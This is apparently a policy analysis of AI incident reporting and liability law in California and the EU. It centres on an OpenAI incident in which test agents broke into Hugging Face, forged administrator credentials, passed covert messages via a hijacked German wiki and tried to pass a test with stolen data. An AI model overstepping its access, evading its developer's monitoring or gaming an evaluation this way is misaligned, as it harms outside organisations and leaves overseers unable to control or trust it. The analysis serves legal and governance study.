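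Details came out slowly. Fortune (2026) reports that in late July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), lists what outsiders still needed to know: how hard the test environment had been to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it.

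The August report answered many of these questions, including some that embarrassed the company. OpenAI admitted that it had not applied its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It said its current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It did not fully explain why the warning in May went no further, and said it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs.

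OpenAI chose to involve three other organizations. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI check its account of what the models did. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behavior and published their own findings.

It is hard to tell whether competition contributed to the breach. OpenAI restarted the tests within days of an outage, which suggests it was in a hurry. But the main model was a research prototype with no launch date, and after the breach OpenAI paused some of its training at what it described as significant cost.

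### Was it a critical safety incident?

Only California's law was in force in July, but all three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
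- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The breach looks most like a loss of control, but nobody was hurt. It also fell far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The remaining possibility is deception, which applies only if every condition is met.

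Arnold and Llerena think the models may have used deceptive techniques, because they bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But deception is hard to define, especially if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. The models may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

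OpenAI's August report added evidence on both sides. The agents forged administrator credentials, which looks like deceiving the developer's systems to defeat its controls. But they also wrote out their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could have read. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters concludes from the August conference talk that OpenAI had the evidence but was not monitoring it, and that concealment was not the main problem.

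The evaluation condition spares companies from reporting deception they deliberately provoked. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, but only against set targets in a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena consider the condition arguably met. The August report strengthens their view, because the unauthorized communication began during training in May, before the July tests.

They consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. A model that can hack on its own could do more damage, but so could a model that has improved in most other ways. This breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, so it was far less severe than the disasters the law describes.

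In August, however, OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" and said its models' abilities now made loss-of-control incidents possible. The condition concerns risk rather than damage, so the small losses at Hugging Face do not determine whether it was met. But "materially increased" implies a comparison, and the law does not specify the baseline.

A developer has to judge all this privately before it knows whether it must report anything. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because a report is meant to help the government find out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous.

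Even if the breach qualified, the law would have required little. OpenAI would have had until August 4, counting from July 20, to give California the date of the incident, a short description and its reasons for thinking the incident qualified. Its public notice of July 21 contained more than that. Incident reports are confidential, so the public may never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

This part of the governance gap is not structural. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California's legislature could require reports of similar breaches by rewriting one definition. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Deception and loss of control would be enough to trigger a report but would no longer be necessary.

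### Does the EU AI Act cover an unreleased model?

The EU's AI Act uses a different term, *serious incident*. Under Article 55(1)(c), companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

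- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. OpenAI's agents took credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. It is not obvious that this was serious harm to property.

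The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI has signed the code. If the five days began when OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face breach, they ended on July 25.

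The Act may not apply to the main model at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release, and that a "provider" is a company that places a model on the market. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release the main model. Küsters therefore concludes that the most consequential AI security incident so far probably falls outside the EU's reporting rules.

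Others disagree. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, that OpenAI's breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also in Lawfare, warns companies not to assume that the EU AI Act exempts a model just because they keep it in-house.

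The best argument for a duty to report is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, took part in the breach alongside an unreleased model. Sol's agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The exemption covers only what happens before release, so it is difficult to apply to Sol. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version of Sol with weaker safeguards than the one it sells. The argument also depends on Sol happening to be included, because OpenAI could have run the same test with the unreleased model alone.

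The Act's duties for models arguably also cover some unreleased models. Under one of its recitals, which are explanatory passages without binding force, the duties should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that they may apply to other internal uses. They might cover a model that does much of the research behind a company's products, but are less likely to cover a prototype that takes a hacking test.

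The computing threshold in California's law applies whether or not a company releases a model, so an unreleased model can still cause a critical safety incident under that law. The main obstacle to a reporting duty in California is the amount of harm, whereas in the EU it is the lack of a release.

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. This does not show that the law required it to, since a company may report an incident as a precaution. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that the AI Office later sent information requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organizations. It adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies.

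Küsters calls the EU's gap structural because the most demanding tests take place before release. But the EU could close it on its own, at least for companies that want to sell there. Küsters suggests that the Commission use guidance or the Code of Practice to clarify how companies should report incidents during testing. Aviation offers a precedent because independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

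### The German wiki and OpenAI's framework

A reporting duty also fails if the company does not notice the incident or does not consider it serious. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5 and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the models had pursued aims their developer did not intend. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks.

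The agents stole nothing from the wiki, and nobody has shown measurable harm, so three of California's four categories do not apply. The fourth raises the same difficulties as the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web notes that the EU's deadlines also depend on concrete kinds of harm, so an incident like this has no obvious reporting deadline. Yet the incident was an early sign of the unauthorized communication that made the July breach possible. A government that had learned of it in the spring could have asked OpenAI what it was doing to stop such behavior.

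News reports conflict about whether OpenAI told the EU about the wiki. The Next Web says the Commission confirmed receiving a report about it. Euractiv says OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. Euractiv's account seems more reliable because it distinguishes between the incidents, while the Commission's remarks about a report could easily have referred to the Hugging Face breach.

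Euractiv describes another case that OpenAI did not formally report. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. The Act's wording allows a narrow interpretation.

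When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it said it was "past time for us to define standards" for disclosing misalignment and promised a framework within weeks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. OpenAI kept that promise on September 16, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) add in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

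The framework covers misalignment whether or not it causes harm, so it could apply to cases that the laws don't cover. But it is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it as freely as Anthropic changed its pledge to pause. California could enforce it only if OpenAI wrote it into its safety framework under SB 53, and even then OpenAI could amend it.

### Who could recover damages?

Hugging Face had the clearest claim. California's computer crime statute lets the owner of a computer system sue an intruder for compensation, including the cost of checking what the intruder changed. However, the owner must prove that the defendant acted "knowingly". OpenAI's staff did not tell the models to attack Hugging Face and did not know about the attack until it was over.

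A California law in force since January 2026 helps victims a little. A company that developed or used an AI system can no longer defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law removes only that defense, so the victim still has to prove everything else, including what the company knew.

Hugging Face could instead have argued that OpenAI was negligent, which would not require proof that it knew. Plenty of evidence supports this claim. OpenAI had turned off safeguards, missed a warning in May and restarted the tests soon after an outage. It also gave the models tasks that may have had no solution. By its own count, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. However, American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have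 no contract or other special relationship.

Other possible claimants lost less. The models also used four accounts on four other services and broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Few of these victims would find a lawsuit worth the cost.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on September 29. Hugging Face had not sued by then. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of causing the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding the facts, so alleging it is an attempt to avoid having to prove actual knowledge. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

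LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, directly or through its agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It is not asking for damages, which private plaintiffs cannot recover under the law it sued under, California's Unfair Competition Law. To sue, LASST must show that it lost something itself, and it says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing officials and the public about the breach. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in a case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna.

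Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said there were "structural reasons" why Hugging Face had not acted. The two companies have reason to stay on good terms because OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in OpenAI's July notice that his company was grateful for the collaboration. Huxiu observes that this arrangement makes it easy to forget that a person who did the same things would have committed a series of crimes. Hugging Face may also have decided that its losses were too small to justify a suit.

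The case also shows that liability can fail as a deterrent because victims may not sue even when they know who harmed them. OpenAI publicly traced this harm to itself, so the chance of tracing it (q in the earlier inequality) was effectively 1, but the obvious victim still did not sue. A reporting duty can help victims learn whom to sue, but it does not necessarily give them a reason to sue.

### Would a broader duty discourage testing?

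A company that must report every problem it finds may not look as hard, an objection Arnold and Llerena take seriously. If a law requires companies to report what their risk assessments reveal but does not require thorough assessments, a company can avoid reporting by doing fewer or weaker ones. OpenAI's breach happened during a test meant to reveal dangerous abilities, and fewer such tests would leave everyone worse informed.

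But leaving disclosure voluntary also discourages openness. LASST built much of its complaint from OpenAI's own technical report and METR's. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and the EU's AI Office asked for more information after finding that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. A rival that kept quiet about a similar incident would have avoided all this. A duty that applied to every developer would reduce the disadvantage of being open, at least if the authorities could catch companies that broke it.

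Arnold and Llerena propose several ways to limit the harm to testing. The law could set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that companies could not avoid reporting by not looking for problems. It could also let companies combine and anonymize reports of less serious incidents, and keep trade secrets confidential. Periodic reports would suit many incidents better than urgent reports, and would reduce the temptation to rush assessments just before a release. During an emergency, a company could send a short notice and provide the details later.

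The Commission has also tried to reassure companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. That may help with regulators, but it does not stop a plaintiff from using the facts in it. American aviation goes further. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could cover incidents in which an agent reaches the internet without permission but does nothing there, while still allowing legal action over a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

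The number of incidents is a separate problem. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of problematic behavior by AI agents. A small state office could not read a detailed account of each one, and important cases might get lost. Arnold and Llerena would require brief reports on a wide range of incidents and reserve the more demanding duties for a narrower set.

Nobody yet knows where to draw these lines. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and that published proposals often conflicted. This uncertainty is a good reason to let an agency adjust the definition as it learns, as Arnold and Llerena recommend, instead of waiting for a legislature to amend it after each unexpected incident. New York's new office could try this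 from January.

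## The EU AI Act's timetable from proposal to enforcement

The EU already has a specialized regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models. But the Commission could not investigate or fine those providers until August 2, 2026, more than five years after it proposed the AI Act. Each stage of the Act has a date, so it is possible to measure the delay and ask how much of it competition caused.

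### Sixty-three months

The legal dates below come from the AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) and its amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The last column gives examples of leading models that companies released since the date in the previous row.

| Date | Event | Months since proposal | Months since ChatGPT | Models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 | | |
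| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 | 0 | |
| December 9, 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act | 31 | 12 | GPT-4, Llama 2 |
| August 1, 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 | 20 | Claude 3, GPT-4o |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models | 51 | 32 | o1, DeepSeek-R1 |
| August 2, 2026 | Commission can fine their providers | 63 | 44 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules begin for most high-risk systems | 79 | 60 | |
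| August 2, 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk systems in regulated products | 87 | 68 | |

The Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models 44 months after ChatGPT appeared. Negotiators took 12 of those months to agree on a text, and formal adoption and publication took nearly eight more. The other 24, more than half the total, were waiting periods that legislators wrote into the Act. During the first year of waiting, providers had no duties under these rules. During the second, they had duties, but the Commission could not yet investigate, order changes or impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

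OpenAI replaced GPT-4 in ChatGPT in April 2025, three months before any of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models applied. The Act gives models that were already on the EU market in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. That two-year period is nearly eight times as long as the best closed model's recent 93-day lead over open-weight rivals.

The AI Act's timetable was not slow by EU standards. The General Data Protection Regulation took 76 months from proposal to application and, like the AI Act, gave companies two years to prepare. The AI Act's waiting periods therefore look more like legislative habit than a response to the AI race. They are better suited to a law that requires companies to reorganize how they handle data than to one that covers products companies replace every few months.

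### A draft built around fixed uses

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel writes in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (The Regulatory Review) that ChatGPT and similar models, which have many uses, did not fit this design, so legislators had to add a second layer of rules based on what a model can do.

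National governments had been discussing general-purpose AI since 2021, so ChatGPT did not take EU lawmakers entirely by surprise. The governments' common position, adopted six days after ChatGPT's release, already covered general-purpose AI but left the details to a later Commission decision. The European Parliament proposed firmer duties in June 2023.

Competition became an issue in the negotiations that November, when France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving the most capable models to codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Emborg, writing in Verfassungsblog days after the deal, describes companies that lobbied to keep such models out of the Act and promoted the idea that slowing AI down was impossible or strategically unwise. Negotiators reached agreement within weeks of the three governments' proposal, so this dispute can explain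 only a small part of the 63 months. It probably had more influence on what the rules required.

The agreement created two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

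The rules for high-risk systems still depend on a list of uses. Parliament wanted the Commission to be able to add whole new areas to that list, which Emborg favored as a way to keep up with technology. The final Act lets the Commission add uses only within the existing areas, so covering a use outside them requires new legislation.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, so companies needed more detailed guidance. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The code was due under the Act by May 2, 2025, but came out on July 10, 23 days before the duties began.

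OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign, so each must find another way to show that it meets the obligations covered by the parts it didn't sign. Signatories with systemic-risk models must write a safety framework and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. Much therefore depends on standards that the company sets for itself, as under California's SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the AI Act lets the AI Office test a model and order the provider to reduce its risks.

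The original Act also let the Commission give a code general validity throughout the EU. Legislators removed that power in the 2026 amendment, reasoning that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need such approval. This removed one way to turn the voluntary code into a general rule.

### Why the high-risk dates moved

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, dated November 19, 2025, proposed postponing them. The final amendment delayed the August 2026 date by 16 months and the August 2027 date by 12 months.

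The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and enforcement authorities were not ready. The Act sets requirements such as managing risk and ensuring accuracy, and the standards are supposed to specify how companies meet them. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching legal requirement. The European standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for finishing the standards, and many member states were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Legislators concluded that keeping the August date would raise costs unjustifiably. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which covers the deal that Parliament and national governments reached in May 2026, gives the same explanation, as does Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

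The standards were late, but the politics had also changed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank and author of an influential report on European competitiveness, called for a pause on the high-risk rules. Two months later the Commission proposed such a pause. The standards had already missed their deadline when Regnier ruled out a pause, so their lateness alone does not explain why the Commission changed its position.

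The original proposal would have tied the new dates to the readiness of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for the first group, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which give companies certainty but mean the rules will not apply sooner if the standards are finished early.

The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on June 16, and the amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. The amendment took less than eight months from proposal to adoption, compared with about 38 for the original Act. The comparison is a little unfair, because moving a date is much easier than designing a regulatory system. But the amendment also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and the ban applied from December 2, 2026,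 less than six months after Parliament's vote. The EU can evidently legislate on AI quickly when its institutions agree on what they want.

The postponement also increases the number of systems exempt from the rules. If a company has lawfully sold or put into use even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This creates a first-mover advantage, because a company that releases a product in November 2027 avoids obligations that a rival releasing one in December will face. The advantage is smaller for AI products that need frequent redesign.

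### Staff and expertise

On July 20, 2026, the Commission adopted its detailed procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). Its enforcement powers began 13 days later. The procedures cover, among other things, how the Commission gets access to models to test them.

The Act's scientific panel of outside experts, which can alert the AI Office when a model poses a systemic risk, was also late. A Commission press release reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that the 60-member panel had only "recently held its first meeting" when enforcement was about to start, two years after the Act entered into force. The same release announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as lead scientific adviser.

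*EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis, 2026) reports that two AI Office units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, employed 71 people in total. The Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, for a total of roughly 111. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. In November, Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, more than the current staff of both units combined.

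The Act had fixed the 2026 start date for these powers two years earlier, so staff shortages cannot explain the timing, but they may well determine how quickly the Commission uses the powers. Legislators seem to have recognized the problem, because the 2026 amendment calls for enough permanent, technically expert staff to enforce the Act within a reasonable time.

### Enforcement since August 2026

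Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, and that supervision had been very cooperative until then. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release.

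The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. Some had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. A year after the duty began, many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none. This is fairly direct evidence that a transparency duty accomplishes little while nobody can enforce it, though some companies may have been unsure whether the duty covered them.

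The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins then became the main test of the new powers. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on September 11 Regnier told journalists it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. By October 9 the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

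*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked the companies how many incidents there had been, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research, but lawyers dispute that reading.

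Four months into its new powers, the Commission had fined nobody under these rules and announced no formal case. Four months is a short time for a regulator. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. At that pace, a case opened against OpenAI this winter would finish around the end of 2028, by which time the models involved would be long obsolete.

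### How large a fine would have to be

The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of sales. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million.

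Suppose finishing a required risk assessment would delay this company's model by three months and cost it 2% of one quarter's sales, or $250 million. Unlike damages, a fine does not require an accident, so the company compares the $250 million with the chance of a fine multiplied by its size. If it expects the maximum fine, it waits if it thinks the chance of a fine is above one in six. If it expects a tenth of the maximum, $150 million, it releases the model even if the fine is certain.

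X's fine was €120 million, so the lower figure is realistic. The long wait for a decision further weakens the deterrent, because a company can earn money from a model for years before it pays a fine. An order to withdraw a model from the EU might deter a company more than a fine, since it could stop those earnings at once.

### The dispute over a pause

Draghi wanted to pause the high-risk stage until the EU better understood its drawbacks. There is a reasonable case for this, since companies that must comply before standards exist may spend heavily on precautions that turn out to be wrong. But a pause would produce little evidence about the drawbacks, because nobody would be following the rules yet.

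Schrepel shares Draghi's worry about innovation but thinks a pause leaves the Act's design flaws in place. The Act has no system for continuously monitoring its own effects, and the Commission controls how revision proceeds. Schrepel would collect data on outcomes and require the EU to revise the law when, for example, reported incidents or small companies' compliance costs exceeded a set threshold. Legislators could then tighten rules as well as relax them. But this plan depends on reliable incident data, which the EU will not get if companies interpret their reporting duties narrowly. The Omnibus is also evidence that the Act is less rigid than Schrepel suggests, at least when governments want to relax it.

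Delay can also reward companies for not preparing. A company that was ready for August 2026 paid for its precautions 16 months before it had to, while a less careful rival avoided that early expense. Until July, neither could be sure that the date would move. Companies that expect another postponement now have less reason to prepare for December 2027, and if many of them are unready, the case for another delay becomes stronger. The lack of standards excuses a company that could not prepare properly without the technical details, but not one that had yet to work out which of its systems were high-risk.

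Others want the existing rules enforced more aggressively. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, Pour Demain, The Future Society, CeSIA and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves.

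### Competition or lawmaking?

Competition explains why ChatGPT arrived when it did and why its successors followed so quickly, but it explains much less of the legislative delay. Nineteen of the 63 months had passed before ChatGPT appeared, and 24 were waiting periods of the usual length for EU laws. Without that competition, the Act would probably have taken about as long, though fewer powerful models would have come out in the meantime.

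The EU could have shortened this part of the gap by itself. If the duties and the power to fine had both begun when the Act entered into force, the lag after ChatGPT would have been 20 months instead of 44. But companies would have had no code to follow, and the AI Office would have had very few people to enforce the rules. California's SB 53 took effect less than six months after it was expanded, but it requires much less than the AI Act, and legislators had already debated a stricter bill.

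Competition had a larger role in the postponement of the high-risk rules. Most of those rules concern uses such as hiring and credit, where nobody is racing to build the first powerful AI, but European leaders worried that compliance costs would leave their companies further behind American and Chinese ones. This resembles the "Regulation Sacrifice" that Abiri describes, except that the EU was trying to catch up rather than protect a lead. The EU had a practical reason to postpone the rules because the standards were late, and its fear of falling behind made it more willing to do so.

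## The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive and its new product liability rules

When the Commission fines an AI company, the people harmed by the company's system receive none of the money. To get compensation they have to sue, mostly under national laws that are much older than AI. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such lawsuits easier to win, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. New product liability rules from the same package became law and apply from December 9, 2026. They make software companies liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but only individuals can claim compensation, and only for some kinds of loss.

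### Why victims struggle to prove fault

Under ordinary fault rules, a victim has to prove that the defendant did something wrong, that harm occurred, and that the wrong caused the harm. If an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient a dangerous overdose, the patient can easily prove the injury, but fault and causation are difficult to prove.

The pump's maker may have bought the AI system from a software company, which trained it on somebody else's data. A clinic then chose the settings. Each can blame the others. To prove that one of them was careless, the patient usually needs that company's own test results and training records. The patient must then show that the mistake caused this particular dose, although even the developer may be unable to explain why the system chose it.

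The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) attributes these problems to AI's opacity, autonomy and complexity, and warns that high costs may deter victims from suing. It also presents liability rules as good for business. In a 2020 survey, companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as their main external obstacle, because they could not predict how courts would treat them.

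### What the 2022 proposal would have changed

The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. A patient who asked the pump's maker for its records and was refused could have gone to court, even before suing for damages. If the claim looked plausible, the court could have ordered the maker to hand over the necessary evidence while protecting trade secrets. The patient could also have obtained evidence from companies outside the lawsuit, after first trying to get it from the defendant. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove.

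The directive would also have created a *rebuttable presumption* of causation, which means that the court accepts a causal link unless the defendant disproves it. According to the articles reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, this required three things:

- The defendant had broken a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage.
- It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced what the AI system did.
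- The system's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the damage.

If the software company had trained the pump's system on poor data, for example, the court would have presumed that the data caused the wrong dose. The patient would still have had to prove that the dose caused the injury. Failing to file paperwork with a regulator would not have triggered the presumption, because it is unlikely to change a dose.

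The directive offered victims only modest help. They still had to establish fault, and only certain breaches of the AI Act counted against the provider of a high-risk system. The directive also left out cases in which the AI system only advised a person who then made the harmful decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) prefers strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. The patient would then not have to work out which company in the supply chain made the mistake.

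### The withdrawal

The Commission announced on February 11, 2025 that it planned to withdraw the directive, and formally withdrew it on October 6. It said governments were unlikely to agree on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted in December against suing the Commission over the decision.

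The Commission's stated reason for the withdrawal was a forecast. The history in the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* shows that work stopped until the AI Act was finished and that national governments had held only preliminary discussions in the Council. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in early 2025, wanted to continue, and Parliament's lead committee had planned to vote in January 2026. Commissioner Jozef Síkela has since said there was "a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward". The Commission may have known more about governments' views than the public record shows, but it gave up on the directive before either Parliament or the Council had adopted a position.

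Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive. The Commission announced it on the day that US Vice President JD Vance criticized European technology regulation at a summit in Paris, but the timing is weak evidence of a link because the Commission prepares its yearly plans well in advance.

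In May 2025, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The argument about timing was reasonable, because the AI Act's main duties and the new product liability rules did not yet apply and nobody could know which victims they would leave without help. Businesses had also told the Commission they feared rules that would hold back innovation.

Supporters replied that some of the gaps were already obvious. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the directive, argues in CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* that victims cannot get the logs and model documentation they need. Developers can also use contracts to shift the risk onto small European companies that build on their models. Zenner expects the lack of common rules to hurt small companies most, because they cannot afford lawyers in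 27 countries. The directive had supporters on both the left and the right. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei* reports that Voss and Benifei, an Italian socialist, asked the Commission to revive an updated version.

The EU did not need foreign partners to close this part of the governance gap. By default, the law of the country where the damage occurs governs such claims, so the directive would also have helped Europeans harmed by American or Chinese systems.

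### Liability without fault for software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but they do not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. A warning label does not make an unsafe product safe. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable if that behavior causes harm.

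The two directives would have complemented each other:

| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
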